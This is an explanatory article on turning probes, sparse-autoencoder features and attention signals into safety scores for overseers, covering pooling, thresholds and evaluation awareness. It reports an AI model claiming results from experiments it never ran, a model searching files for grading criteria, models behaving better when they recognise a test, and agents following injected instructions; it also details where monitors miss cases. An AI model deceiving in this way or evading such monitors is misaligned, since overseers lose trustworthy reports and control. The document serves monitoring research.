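# Combining internal model signals into one safety score without misleading overseers

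## Internal signals, summary scores and the people who read them

An *internal signal* is a number that software reads from inside an AI model while the model processes text, as opposed to a judgement of the model's output. An *overseer* here means anyone who uses these numbers, such as a safety team choosing which conversations to review, an outside auditor, or a manager deciding whether to release a *checkpoint* (a saved copy of the model at one point in its training). No overseer can read every signal, because a single conversation produces millions. So somebody combines the signals into fewer numbers, sometimes just one, and the method can change which of two models looks more dangerous.

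### Heads, features and probes

A language model cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer it computes a vector of numbers, called the *activation*, for each token. The layers also contain *attention heads*, components that determine which earlier tokens influence the current one. A head divides a fixed amount of attention among those tokens, so software can add up the share given to any stretch of text.

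*Attention Tracker* (2024) turned this into a detector for prompt injection, an attack in which someone hides instructions in an email or web page that the model will read. The detector uses a "focus score", which measures how much attention the final token gives to the user's instruction. *Attention-based Classification for Indirect Prompt Injection* (Kawasaki and Lee, 2026) defines the score for one head as the attention on the instruction divided by the combined attention on the instruction and the outside data. With 0.30 on the instruction and 0.20 on the data, the score is 0.30 / 0.50 = 0.60. If a hidden command shifts those figures to 0.12 and 0.36, the score falls to 0.25.

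A *feature* is a direction in activation space that tends to respond to one concept. Developers usually find features with a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that learns to rewrite each activation as a mixture of a few directions from a very long list. To read one feature on one token, the autoencoder multiplies each number in the activation by the matching number in the feature's direction, adds up the products and a constant, and sets weak results to zero. A person or another model then looks at the texts that activate the feature and proposes a label, such as "sabotage-related". The label is a hypothesis and may be wrong or too broad. *DECODE* (2026) scores labels by how well they separate texts that activate the feature from random texts that don't, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5.

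To build a *probe* for a concept such as deception, developers collect labelled examples of honest and deceptive answers, record the activations, and fit a small classifier that tells the two groups apart. The classifier is usually logistic regression, as in *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring* (Tillman and Mossing, 2025). It multiplies each number in the activation by a weight, then adds up the results and a constant. For a toy activation of (2, −1, 3), with weights 0.5, 1 and 0.4 and a constant of −0.2, the sum is 1.0 − 1.0 + 1.2 − 0.2 = 1.0. This sum is the *logit*. The logistic function, 1 / (1 + e^−logit), converts it to a probability, here 0.73; a logit of 0 gives 0.50 and a logit of 2 gives 0.88. These probabilities reflect the mix of examples in the training data. If half the training examples were lies, the probe's 0.73 is not the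 real chance of a lie in ordinary use, where lies are presumably much rarer.

The number of internal signals grows quickly. The small version of Qwen2 that Kawasaki and Lee tested has 336 attention heads. The autoencoder in *DECODE* turns the 3,584 numbers in one layer's activation into 16,384 features for Gemma-2-9b, an open-weight Google model. Tillman and Mossing, who work at OpenAI, trained an autoencoder with about 512,000 features on activations from GPT-4o. An autoencoder gives a reading for each feature at each token, so a conversation of 2,000 tokens yields almost 33 million readings at a single layer of Gemma, nearly all of them zero. Probes also multiply, because developers want one for each concept and often fit one for each layer as well.

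In 2025, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues trained probes on Meta's Llama-3.3-70B to detect "high-stakes" conversations, in which a wrong answer could do real harm. They closed by asking whether a monitoring system might run 50 or more concept probes at once on every interaction, but they did not test this. Running many probes is appealing because probes for different concepts may fail on different texts. For instance, their high-stakes probe raised a false alarm over a food delivery that came through an emergency exit, presumably because of the word "emergency". A deception probe might well not have flagged that sentence.

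Someone has to decide how to act on the outputs of fifty probes. Suppose each probe raises a false alarm on 1% of harmless conversations. If the errors are independent, about 39% of harmless conversations (1 − 0.99^50) set off at least one alarm. Real probes probably share some of their errors, which would lower that figure. Even so, a single combined score starts to look attractive.

### Thresholds and rankings

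Any score that triggers an alarm needs a *threshold*, the value above which the alarm goes off. Suppose a score gives four harmful conversations the values 8, 6, 5 and 3, and five harmless ones 7, 4, 2, 1 and 0. With the threshold at 4.5, the alarm catches three of the four harmful conversations, a *detection rate* of 75%. It also goes off on one of the five harmless ones, a *false positive rate* of 20%. Raising the threshold to 7.5 removes the false alarm but cuts the detection rate to 25%.

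Researchers often report *AUROC* instead, because it needs no threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen bad case scores higher than a randomly chosen good one, with ties counting half. The example has 4 × 5 = 20 pairs. The harmful conversation scores higher in 5 + 4 + 4 + 3 = 16 of them, so the AUROC is 0.80, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

If one harmless score changes from 7 to 9, an overseer who will tolerate no false alarms must set the threshold at 9, where the alarm catches no harmful cases. The AUROC falls only to 0.75, which makes the loss look minor.

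Real monitors can have a high AUROC and still miss most of the cases they should catch when false alarms are kept low. In *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, Gao (2026) tested a probe on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which tool-using agents run into hidden instructions. The probe had an AUROC of 0.92, but at a threshold meant to hold false alarms to 5%, it caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent carried out the attacker's goal at least once. Part of the explanation is that the AUROC ranked single attempts, while each alarm covered a whole case of ten attempts, so one high reading among the safe attempts was enough for a false alarm. What a single alarm covers is called the *alarm unit*, and it may be a token, a message, a conversation or a task. The exact zero is unreliable because 38 cases is a small sample, two short of the minimum that Gao had set in advance. McKenzie and colleagues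 found a milder gap. Their best probes averaged an AUROC above 0.91 but caught only about 43% of high-stakes conversations at a false positive rate of 1%.

### Where many readings become one

Readings collapse in four places: across tokens, across heads or layers, across signals, and across conversations.

*Pooling* reduces token-by-token readings to one value for a text. Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview (the safety report that accompanies a model) describes a simple version. Anthropic selected features for concepts such as deception, reward hacking and unsafe behaviour, and took each feature's maximum over each training transcript. It flagged a transcript when that maximum reached the 99th percentile of a calibration set. A Claude model then clustered the flagged transcripts and discarded uninteresting ones, such as those where the model was only reading about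 the concept, and people reviewed the most worrying clusters. In one flagged transcript, a "strategic manipulation" feature was active while the model searched the file system for grading criteria. Anthropic describes no step that adds the features into an overall score. People read transcripts at the end of this process, which is a point in its favour, but the automated steps choose which ones they see.

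Some methods combine signals across layers or attention heads with a plain average. *Telling FIBS* (2026) describes probes for sabotage and deception that give one logit per layer, then converts each logit to a probability and averages over six layers. *Attention Tracker* averages focus on the instruction across the heads where that focus dropped most clearly under attack in a set of training examples.

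Such an average can lose most of the information. Kawasaki and Lee used AgentDojo to train and test both the plain average and a classifier that gives each head its own weight. Across five models, the mean AUROC was 0.62 for the average and 0.94 for the classifier. Some of that gain probably comes from heads whose focus on the instruction rises under attack, which the plain average leaves out. However, the AgentDojo data had only 51 samples, and on a simpler set of one-message attacks the plain average scored higher, at 0.98 against 0.92.

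Bouger, Teglia and Loubet Moundi (2026) offer a head-level score that makes the arithmetic of collapsing easy to see. They studied a twelve-layer classifier whose job is to label prompts as "injection" or "benign", and their Influence Score measures how far each attention head pushes the verdict one way or the other. For each head they multiply three numbers:

S = Δ × C × α

Here Δ is the head's push on the logit, positive towards "injection" and negative towards "benign". C is the head's share of its layer's attention output, and α is that layer's share among all the layers. The total score adds S over every head in every layer. Suppose one head has Δ = 2, C = 0.5 and α = 0.1, which gives S = 0.10. Another head in the same layer has Δ = −4 and C = 0.25, which gives S = −0.10. Their scores sum to zero, the same total as for two heads that had no effect on the logit.

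Bouger and colleagues interpret a total near zero as a sign that opposing heads cancel, but the total alone does not show whether cancellation produced it. They also tracked the positive and negative sums separately over 30,000 prompts and found that, for attacks the classifier missed, the push towards "benign" grew in the last layers. Statisticians use the term *compensability* for the degree to which a good reading on one signal can cancel a bad reading on another. A *veto rule* limits compensability by triggering a review whenever one signal is extreme, whatever the total.

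It is unclear how much of the real mechanism the Influence Score captures. When Bouger and colleagues switched off the six heads with the highest scores on correctly caught attacks, the classifier lost 257 detections out of roughly 10,000 attacks. It lost 161 when they picked six heads by Δ alone, and 117 when they picked them by C alone. The order changed for the heads that dominated on harmless prompts, where Δ alone found the more important ones. These effects are modest. The model under study is itself a detector, so the score explains a classifier's verdicts and does not rate a chatbot's safety.

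Tillman and Mossing collapse many signals into one score. They take each feature's maximum over a passage, keep around 1,000 features whose averages differ most between the two classes, and feed these to one classifier, which learns its weights from labelled examples. This works for a question like "does this passage contain harassment?" because people can label the examples by reading them. No such set of correct answers exists for "how worrying is this checkpoint?", so somebody has to choose the weights by judgement.

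Collapsing across conversations gets the least attention of the four, perhaps because it seems harmless. A checkpoint that scores 0 on 995 test conversations and 20 on the other five has the same average, 0.1, as one that scores 0.1 on all thousand. An overseer would want to know which kind of checkpoint they are reviewing, and the average doesn't show this.

Some internal readings start as text and are given a number only later. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, describes a tool that turns an activation into a sentence or two of plain English. An investigator program built on Claude looks for places where these explanations differ from what the model wrote. In one coding session, the model reported that its new version won "in my runs", although it had run nothing, and the explanations at those tokens described an invented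 experiment. Claude then grouped the findings into patterns, and people reviewed the groups. Each pattern gets a rating on a five-point scale for how informative the decoded state is about the model's motives.

### Composite indicators

A *composite indicator* is a single number made by rescaling, weighting and combining several indicators. The best-known example is the United Nations' Human Development Index, which combines health, education and income. The standard manual is the *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), written by the OECD, an intergovernmental body, and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC). It has ten steps: define what the number should measure; select the indicators; fill in missing data; study how the indicators move together; put them on a common scale (*normalisation*); weight and combine them; test how much the result depends on these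 choices; return to the data to see what drives the score; compare the score with other measures; and present it.

In the weighting step, a signal's *nominal weight* is its weight in the formula. Its *effective weight* is how much it actually influences the score, given its spread and its correlation with the other signals. In the testing step, *uncertainty analysis* means recomputing the score under many reasonable choices to see how much it changes, and *sensitivity analysis* means finding which choice causes the change.

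People have long disagreed about whether to combine indicators into a single number. The OECD manual describes "aggregators", who think such a number can capture something real and also gets people's attention, and "non-aggregators", who would stop at a good set of separate indicators because they find the weights arbitrary. A single number is easier to interpret than a long list and easier to follow over time, but it can hide a serious failing in one dimension. For AI oversight this seems the strongest objection, since the one bad reading may be what the overseer is there to find. Using separate indicators doesn't fully avoid arbitrary weights, however. An overseer can't review 16,384 features, so someone has to choose which ones to show, and leaving a feature out gives it a weight of zero.

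Nobody seems to have published a composite indicator of internal signals that follows the ten steps. The closest work applies all or part of the method to other things. The *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* (2026) ranks countries, and its audit found that the weights and the combining rule mattered most for a few countries, mainly in the middle of the ranking. *Measuring What Matters* (2025) scores AI producers on evidence about their governance, *The Token Efficiency Index* (2026) scores how efficiently organisations use AI tokens, and *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (2026) scores models' behaviour. Research on model internals provides measurements for individual steps, such as averaging heads.

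The case for applying methods for scoring countries to model internals such as attention heads is therefore mostly theoretical. It is strong for the arithmetic, because a weighted average works the same way on literacy rates and on logits. It is weaker wherever the method assumes that people agree on what an indicator means. People know roughly what a year of schooling is, but they are much less sure what a feature labelled "sabotage" represents.

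### Two checkpoints

In an invented example, a developer reads the same four signals from two checkpoints, P and Q, on the same test conversations. For comparison, the developer has also read these signals on a large collection of harmless conversations, the benign reference. Each signal's standard deviation (SD) in this reference measures how far a typical harmless reading lies from the average.

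In every row, a higher value is more worrying. The European Commission's *Your 10-Step Pocket Guide to Composite Indicators & Scoreboards* likewise calls for all indicators to point in the same direction before any are combined. The attention signal is the drop in the share of attention that selected heads give to the safety instructions. The evaluation-awareness probe checks for signs that the model represents the conversation as a test, which matters because a model might behave better in tests than in use. When Anthropic suppressed such representations in an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, misbehaviour in automated audits rose moderately.

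| Signal | Benign mean | Benign SD | Benign min | Benign max | P | Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deception probe (logit) | 0 | 1 | −4 | 6 | 1 | 2 |
| Sabotage-related feature (activation) | 2 | 2 | 0 | 50 | 12 | 2 |
| Loss of attention to safety instructions (share) | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| Evaluation-awareness probe (logit) | 0 | 1 | −4 | 6 | 0 | 2 |

Checkpoint Q reads higher than checkpoint P on three of the four signals, but none of its readings is more than two standard deviations above the benign average. P is at the benign average on two signals and one standard deviation above it on deception. P is five standard deviations above average on the sabotage-related feature, but this is less alarming than it sounds because at least one harmless conversation pushed the same feature to 50. Which checkpoint deserves more concern?

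## Deciding what the score should mean and which signals belong in it

Whether P or Q should score higher depends on what the overseer is worried about. For deception, the most direct evidence is the deception probe, which is higher for Q (2 against 1). For sabotage, it is the sabotage-related feature, which is higher for P (12 against 2). The choice of *target*, the property the score should measure, therefore reverses the ranking before anyone has picked a weight.

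The OECD manual puts this definition first, advising builders to start from what they want to measure rather than from the indicators they already have. This is hard to do with model internals, since anyone with an autoencoder has thousands of labelled features available. The manual also warns against mixing inputs with outputs. For example, an index of innovation performance should count new products but not research spending, because a country can spend a lot on research without inventing much.

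It is easy to mistakenly combine signals for different claims into one safety score. Suppose a model reads an email containing a hidden instruction to delete files, and ignores it. A score for "the input is dangerous" should be high, while scores for "the model will act harmfully" and "the model is deceptive" should be low. The deception score would stay low even if the model deleted the files, provided it openly said it was doing so. An average of signals for all three would be hard to interpret in either case.

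### The Operational Validity Contract

Gao proposes that developers fill in eight fields before they claim that a monitor works, and calls the result an Operational Validity Contract. The right-hand column gives the entries for Gao's test on AgentDojo.

| Field | What the developer specifies | Entry for AgentDojo |
|---|---|---|
| Target | The event or property to predict | The agent carries out the attacker's goal |
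| Observability | What a rival monitor could see at that moment without reading activations | The whole visible history, including the tool result that contains the attack |
| Identity | What counts as the same case, so that no case is in both the training and test data | The user's task, with the same model throughout |
| Timing | When the monitor takes its reading | Just after the agent receives the attack, before it acts |
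| Unit | What one alarm covers | Ten attempts at one task |
| Comparator | The rival that the monitor has to beat | A text classifier plus forecasts from a larger model |
| Calibration | The separate data and the rule that set the threshold | The highest-scoring safe attempt in each of a separate set of cases |
| Cost | What alarms and misses cost | Alarms on safe attempts, weighed against hits on unsafe ones |

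Gao gives a good argument for comparing a probe with a text classifier. A model computes its activations from its input text, so the activations can't hold information about the outcome that the text lacks. A perfect reader of the text would therefore do at least as well as any probe. Real text classifiers are far from perfect, so a probe can still perform better or use less compute in practice, but the developer has to show this by testing the two side by side.

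The completed contract supports one of three levels of claim. The lowest, *representation accessibility*, means that a probe can rank new cases by the target. Gao's AgentDojo probe reached only this level, because adding activations to the text-based monitor did not improve its performance. The next level, *restricted predictive value*, requires a gain over the comparator, which a probe for high-stakes conversations achieved. The highest, *alarm-policy validity*, requires a fixed threshold that, on new cases, keeps false alarms within the set limit and catches enough of the harmful cases. Gao's tests required catching at least 80% of them, and none of the four monitors tested reached this level.

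### Signals that measure something else

A developer can specify the target correctly and still train a probe that tracks something else. Sinha (2026), in *Exposure Is Not Commitment*, separates two things that a monitor of tool-using agents might detect: *exposure*, when the agent has read an attack, and *commitment*, when it goes on to do what the attacker wants.

Sinha ran Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, on 280 workplace cases from AgentDojo. Forty were clean, and the other 240 contained a hidden instruction, such as an order to delete a file. The model ignored the attack in 99 of those 240 cases. In the other 141, its next tool call used a tool listed as unsafe for that attack.

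Sinha first trained a probe with the 141 unsafe cases in one group and all other cases in the other. The probe compares a new activation with the average activation of each group. It separated the 99 attacked-but-safe cases from the clean ones perfectly, with an AUROC of 1.000, but among attacked cases it separated unsafe from safe with an AUROC of only 0.629. It flagged all 141 unsafe cases before the harmful action, but it also flagged all 99 cases in which the model resisted the attack.

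A single overall figure hides this. The probe's AUROC for unsafe cases against all the others was 0.736, which blends an almost perfect result against the 40 clean cases with a weak one against the 99 attacked-but-safe cases:

(40 × 1.00 + 99 × 0.629) / 139 = 0.736

With 400 similar clean cases instead of 40, the same probe would score 0.93. A developer could make this monitor look much better just by adding easy examples to the test.

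Sinha then retrained on attacked cases only, using readings from the two steps before the action. The same kind of probe reached 0.763, and a logistic-regression probe reached 0.853. So the activations contained a usable signal about commitment, and the first probe had missed it because of the groups it was trained on. A classifier that used only word frequencies in the visible text did just as well as the logistic-regression probe, at 0.855. When Sinha kept each user task entirely in either the training or the test data, the logistic-regression probe fell to 0.795 and the word-frequency classifier to 0.780. The model's own forecast of whether it would comply was much worse, at 0.615.

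The logistic probe, the best monitor on familiar data, dropped to 0.572 on four other attack templates, while the simpler probe held at 0.756. This comparison rests on only 33 unsafe cases. Retraining on attacked cases also worked on two other small models, with AUROCs of 0.896 for Mistral-7B and 0.912 for OLMo-2-7B. With the original recipe, the OLMo probe picked up both exposure and commitment, while the Mistral probe picked up commitment but tended to give attacked-but-safe cases lower readings than clean ones. A developer evidently can't tell what a probe measures from how they trained it. All three models ran on the same benchmark, and the attackers did not try to evade the monitor.

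Sinha also tested a fixed-weight composite of four monitors, which scored 0.989. One of the four checks the tool call, after the model has already chosen the unsafe action. That check alone scored 1.000, so the composite was slightly worse than its best component. Because the composite includes this late check, its score is no evidence of early warning. In the contract's terms, its components had different entries for timing.

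Probes for evaluation awareness have a similar problem. Developers often train them to distinguish benchmark questions from ordinary chats, which differ in both layout and purpose. In *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, Devbunova (2026) rewrote ordinary requests as benchmark-style questions. A standard probe on Llama-3.1-8B classed 94.5% of these requests as tests, but none of the conversational test items. After it was retrained on data that mixed both layouts with both purposes, the probe misclassified 7.2% of the rewritten requests. It still classed none of the prompts from two well-known safety benchmarks as tests, so it may not work on safety evaluations, where overseers most need it.

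### Features that stay silent

A feature can respond only to its labelled concept and still miss most examples of it. These misses don't show up in the texts used to label the feature, because those texts all activate it. To measure them, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, collected 15 short texts that activate the feature, for each feature they studied, and asked a language model to write ten more of the same kind. The feature's *sensitivity* is the share of new texts that activate it.

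They applied this to an autoencoder with about a million features, trained on Google's Gemma 2 2B. Of 1,347 features with interpretability scores of at least 0.9, 82 had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, including 23 at 0.2 or less. Flaws in the new texts don't seem to explain the low sensitivity. Human judges, who did not know which texts were which, rated 79% of the texts that had failed to activate a feature as indistinguishable from its real examples, compared with 83% of genuine examples.

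Six percent is a small share, and most features did well, but the filtering probably makes the results look better than they are. Tian and colleagues excluded features that fire rarely, and a feature for sabotage might well be one of those. Average sensitivity also fell as autoencoders grew, from about 0.93 with 65,000 features to about 0.86 with a million. Averages over a whole autoencoder can also mislead. In *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, Zhang and Wang (2026) found that the features contributing most to the total activation tend to be less interpretable and more redundant than the rest, so a developer should test the particular features that go into the score.

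Low sensitivity matters most when a reading is reassuring. Suppose a feature never fires without its concept. When it doesn't fire on a text, the odds that the concept is present fall to 10% of their previous value at a sensitivity of 0.9, but only to 80% at a sensitivity of 0.2. Checkpoint Q's reading on the sabotage-related feature is 2, exactly the benign average, but how reassuring that is depends on the feature's sensitivity, which nobody in the example has measured.

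### Should evaluation awareness go into the sum?

Suppose one checkpoint has a deception signal of 3 and an evaluation awareness signal of 0, and another has the reverse. Adding the signals gives both checkpoints a score of 3. Someone should investigate the first for deception. The second shows no signs of deception, but it may have behaved well because it recognised the test, so it needs a more realistic one. This suggests treating evaluation awareness as a *moderator*, a variable that changes how another variable relates to the outcome.

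Evaluators already use it roughly this way. Anthropic withheld the full results of three extreme scenarios, including one about blackmail, from its system card for Claude Haiku 4.5 because the model had often said it was being tested. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, mention an outside evaluator that declined to assess a frontier model's alignment for the same reason.

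There is a decent reply in favour of adding. Suppose that recognising a test always lowers the deception reading by a fixed amount for each unit of awareness, and call that amount g. Then:

deception in ordinary use = deception in the test + g × awareness

For Q this gives 2 + 2g, which is 2 if g is 0 and 4 if g is 1. For P, whose awareness reading is 0, it gives 1 for any g. Adding the two signals with equal weight is the right correction if g is 1, so the argument depends on whether g is known and stable.

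Evaluation awareness doesn't seem to have one consistent effect on compliance with harmful requests. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) gave harmful requests to 35 open models. Telling the models that a grader would assess the response lowered average compliance from 18.0% to 13.2%, as expected if models behave better in tests. But telling them that the situation was real lowered it more, to 12.2%. Effects also varied widely between models, and the largest drop was 44 percentage points. The kind of test a model suspects may matter as well. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) distinguishes suspicion of a capability test from suspicion of a safety test, and links suspicion of a capability test to compliance.

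The best evidence that g is positive comes from experiments that suppress evaluation awareness inside the model. Besides the Claude Mythos Preview result, *Tim Hua's Shortform* notes that suppression sometimes made Claude Sonnet 4.5 give more misaligned responses. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (Feng, Minegishi and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to be careful with such results. It identifies neurons in the open model QwQ-32B whose activity changes when the model writes that it is in a test. Holding these neurons at their usual values made the model refuse fewer harmful requests, even in runs where it had never mentioned a test. The model's written remarks about testing explained only 4–10% of the fall in refusals. About half occurred because the same neurons also push directly towards refusal. Some of the misbehaviour after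 suppression may therefore come from damage to the refusal mechanism rather than a change in whether the model recognises a test.

Awareness of being tested is also hard to measure. Heidari and colleagues compared an internal probe's readings with what six open models wrote about being in a test, and the correlation never exceeded 0.19 in absolute value. A developer who uses the probe to correct for awareness may therefore make quite a different correction from one who uses the transcripts.

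I would not trust any fixed weight for evaluation awareness. It seems better to report it beside the score and use it to decide how much the reassuring readings count. Alarming readings are still a concern even when they come from a test. The evidence for this approach is not conclusive, because these experiments measured refusals and other behaviour, not whether recognising a test lowers a deception probe's reading. If the score is meant to measure whether the model can tell tests from ordinary use, evaluation awareness is the main signal and belongs in the score.

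Including evaluation awareness in the score changes how P and Q compare. In the order of the original table, P's four signals are 1, 5, 0 and 0 standard deviations above the benign average, and Q's are 2, 0, 1 and 2. A plain average of all four is 1.50 for P and 1.25 for Q. Without evaluation awareness, the fourth signal, the averages are 2.0 and 1.0, so P's lead grows from 0.25 to 1.0.

### Missing signals

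Some signals aren't available for every model. One of Sinha's monitors uses plain-English descriptions of activations, but the tool that generates them was available only for Qwen, so the monitor has no values for Mistral and OLMo. Suppose P has no value for the sabotage-related feature, perhaps because the autoencoder doesn't work on that checkpoint. The table keeps all four signals in the plain average to isolate the effect of the missing value.

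| Treatment of P's missing reading | P | Q | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reading missing | 1.50 | 1.25 | P |
| Average whatever signals each checkpoint has | 0.33 | 1.25 | Q |
| Drop the feature from both checkpoints | 0.33 | 1.67 | Q |
| Fill in the benign average | 0.25 | 1.25 | Q |

All three treatments reverse the ranking, because the missing reading was the one that made P look bad. Dropping the feature from both keeps the two scores comparable, but the score then no longer covers sabotage, and its name and description should reflect that. Averaging the available readings is worse, since the two scores then measure different things under one name. Filling the gap with an estimate (*imputation*) makes the table look complete, but taking that estimate from the benign data or from Q requires assuming that P resembles them, which is what the comparison was meant to test.

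It is more honest to work out which values of the missing reading would change the result. If x is P's missing reading in standard deviations, P's score is (1 + x) / 4, which exceeds Q's 1.25 when x is above 4, or when the activation is above 10. Benign readings alone run from 0 to 50, which would put P's score anywhere from 0 to 6.25. Unless the developer has some other reason to think the activation is below 10, the comparison is undecided. The OECD manual's preferred tool, *multiple imputation*, similarly accounts for uncertainty that a single filled-in value would understate. It fills the gap with several plausible values and carries their spread through to the result.

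Software can also fill gaps without anyone deciding that it should. If a program records Q's missing attention reading as zero, normalisation turns it into (0 − 0.20) / 0.05 = −4 standard deviations. This makes the failed measurement the most reassuring number in the table and lowers Q's average from 1.25 to 0.

Gaps within a signal need a different check because their cause matters. If a disk fault wipes out readings at random, the average of the remaining readings is still unbiased. If the probe fails on long conversations, the developer can compare conversations of similar length. The worst gaps are those caused by the missing value itself, for instance when the software discards very large activations as errors. The manual warns that no statistical test can detect this pattern, and gives the example of rich households that decline to report their income. Developers are better placed than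 survey statisticians to find the cause, though, because they can read the logging code.

### An admission test

Before a signal goes into the score, the developer can put five questions to it:

1. Does it track the target when the likeliest confounder stays the same? For harmful actions, this means comparing attacked runs that turned out safe with attacked runs that didn't. If the uncertainty range for the AUROC includes 0.5, leave the signal out.
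2. Does it fire on new examples of its concept? If it misses many, a high reading can still raise concern, but a low one shouldn't offset other signals.
3. Does the reading exist for every checkpoint in the comparison, and early enough to act on?
4. Does it improve on a good text classifier? If not, it may still be worth keeping for cases where the monitor can't see the text.
5. Does a higher reading always mean more concern? If not, report it beside the score.

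Evaluation awareness fails the fifth question for most targets. If the target is harmful action, the attention signal is the most likely of the other three to fail the first question, since a model may shift its attention towards an attack and then refuse to follow it. The second question is most urgent for the sabotage-related feature, because Q's low reading on it is the main evidence in Q's favour.

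## Reducing token-by-token readings to one value per signal

Each number in the table for P and Q comes from pooling many token-by-token readings. The pooling method matters most when the alarming part of a text is short.

### Eight ways to pool

A probe produces a logit zₜ at each token t of a text with n tokens. The table below lists eight formulas for reducing these logits to one value, with their results on two invented texts of 1,000 tokens each. In the harmful text, ten consecutive tokens somewhere in the middle have a logit of 5 and all the others have 0. In the harmless text, one technical term has a logit of 6 and everything else has 0.

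| Pooling | Formula | Harmful text | Harmless text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | (z₁ + … + zₙ) / n | 0.05 | 0.006 |
| Last token | zₙ | 0 | 0 |
| Maximum | highest zₜ | 5 | 6 |
| Softmax-weighted mean | Σ e^(zₜ/φ) zₜ / Σ e^(zₜ/φ) | 3.0 (φ = 1) | 1.7 |
| Attention-weighted mean | Σ e^(aₜ) zₜ / Σ e^(aₜ) | depends on aₜ | depends on aₜ |
| Maximum of rolling means | highest (zₜ₋ₖ₊₁ + … + zₜ) / k | 5 (k = 10) | 0.6 |
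| Moving average, then maximum | highest mₜ, where mₜ = αzₜ + (1 − α)mₜ₋₁ and m₀ = 0 | 5.0 (α = 0.5) or 3.3 (α = 0.1) | 3.0 or 0.6 |
| MultiMax | sum over heads of each head's highest reading | 5 (one head) | 6 |

The softmax-weighted mean gives more weight to tokens with higher readings. It approaches the plain mean when the temperature φ is very high and the maximum when φ is very low. In the attention-weighted mean, the weights come from a second learned score, aₜ, so a token that is relevant but not alarming can have a large weight and a low reading. The "heads" in MultiMax are several sets of probe weights, not the model's attention heads.

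The mean gives the harmful text a score of only 0.05, because its ten readings of 5 add up to 50 across 1,000 tokens. The maximum preserves the high readings but ranks the harmless text higher. The rolling mean correctly ranks the harmful text higher, by a wide margin, because every window containing the harmless text's lone spike averages it with nine zeros. But if the ten alarming tokens were 100 tokens apart, no window would contain more than one of them, and the harmful text's score would drop to 0.5, below the harmless text's 0.6.

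Longer texts make both problems worse. In a text of 900,000 tokens, the same ten readings would give a mean of about 0.00006, and even the softmax-weighted mean would fall to about 0.008. The maximum would still be 5, but a long harmless text has more chances to produce a high reading. Suppose one harmless token in a million exceeds the threshold, independently of the others. A harmless text of 1,000 tokens then has a 0.1% chance of raising a false alarm, and one of 900,000 tokens has a 59% chance.

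### The Gemini probes

In January 2026, Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind published *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*. They trained probes on the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect prompts that ask for help with cyberattacks. The training set held 3,175 texts, none of them long, because training on long texts takes a lot of compute. The test sets also included long prompts made mostly of computer code, and the harmless ones among these averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

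They trained each probe from 100 random starting points and kept the version with the lowest error on separate validation sets. They also used those sets to choose each probe's threshold, based on a weighted error that gives a false alarm on an ordinary prompt a weight of 50, a missed attack 5, and a false alarm on a harmless security question 2. The validation sets contained only short texts, so the thresholds didn't account for how the probes behave on long ones.

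The first two columns below come closest to isolating the effect of pooling. Both show linear probes trained with mean pooling. After training, one still uses the mean, while the other uses the maximum of a moving average with α = 0.5. Otherwise, the two differ only in their thresholds and possibly in which seed was best. The next two columns similarly compare an attention-weighted probe that keeps its weighted mean after training with one that switches to MultiMax. The last column shows the probe that Kramár and colleagues selected for further work.

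| Error rate (%) | Linear, mean | Linear, moving average | Attention | Attention-trained, MultiMax | Rolling-means attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flags ordinary short prompts | 1.05 | 1.01 | 0.3 | 1.88 | 0.7 |
| Flags short harmless security questions | 11.41 | 16.78 | 10.07 | 17.45 | 6.71 |
| Flags ordinary long prompts | 0.5 | 13.55 | 0.0 | 43.97 | 1.23 |
| Flags harmless multi-turn security conversations | 8.20 | 75.41 | 3.28 | 70.49 | 11.48 |
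| Misses short attacks | 13.69 | 11.37 | 9.98 | 8.35 | 8.58 |
| Misses long attacks | 99.13 | 1.73 | 87.88 | 0.0 | 3.03 |
| Misses multi-turn attacks | 63.32 | 5.41 | 35.91 | 2.70 | 26.25 |
| Misses known jailbreaks | 70.48 | 2.95 | 2.40 | 0.8 | 2.41 |
| Misses attacks rewritten to avoid detection | 47.56 | 14.15 | 43.39 | 3.94 | 42.46 |
| Weighted test error | 6.18 | 8.63 | 3.53 | 21.93 | 2.64 |

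With the mean, the linear probe missed 99.13% of the long attacks and wrongly flagged 0.5% of ordinary long prompts. With the moving average, it missed 1.73% of the attacks but wrongly flagged 13.55% of the ordinary long prompts and 75.41% of the harmless multi-turn conversations about security. The last figure matches 46 out of 61 conversations, so the true rate could plausibly be from 63% to 85%.

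Neither version works well on long prompts. The first almost never flags an attack, and the second flags about one ordinary prompt in seven. The mean has the lower weighted test error, at 6.18% against 8.63%, but this ranking depends on the weights.

The attention-weighted pair shows the same trade-off, so the problem isn't limited to linear probes. Switching to MultiMax cut the share of long attacks missed from 87.88% to zero but raised the false alarm rate on ordinary long prompts from zero to 43.97%.

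I suspect the moving average could do better than this. With α = 0.5, the newest token makes up half of the average, so there is very little smoothing. In the invented harmless text, the lone spike still scores 3.0, compared with 0.6 at α = 0.1. The probe's weights were also poorly matched to the moving average because they were trained with a different kind of pooling. When Kramár and colleagues used MultiMax in training as well as in use, the false alarm rate on ordinary long prompts was 7.76% instead of 43.97%. But a 20-head version of that probe flagged 82.14% of those prompts, so using the same pooling in both stages doesn't guarantee a low false alarm rate.

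The selected probe takes an attention-weighted mean over each ten-token window and reports the highest mean. It missed 3.03% of the long attacks and flagged 1.23% of ordinary long prompts. It also passes the activations through a small neural network first, so its advantage over the linear probes is not all due to pooling. The plain attention probe, which also has that network, is a fairer comparison. It missed 87.88% of the long attacks.

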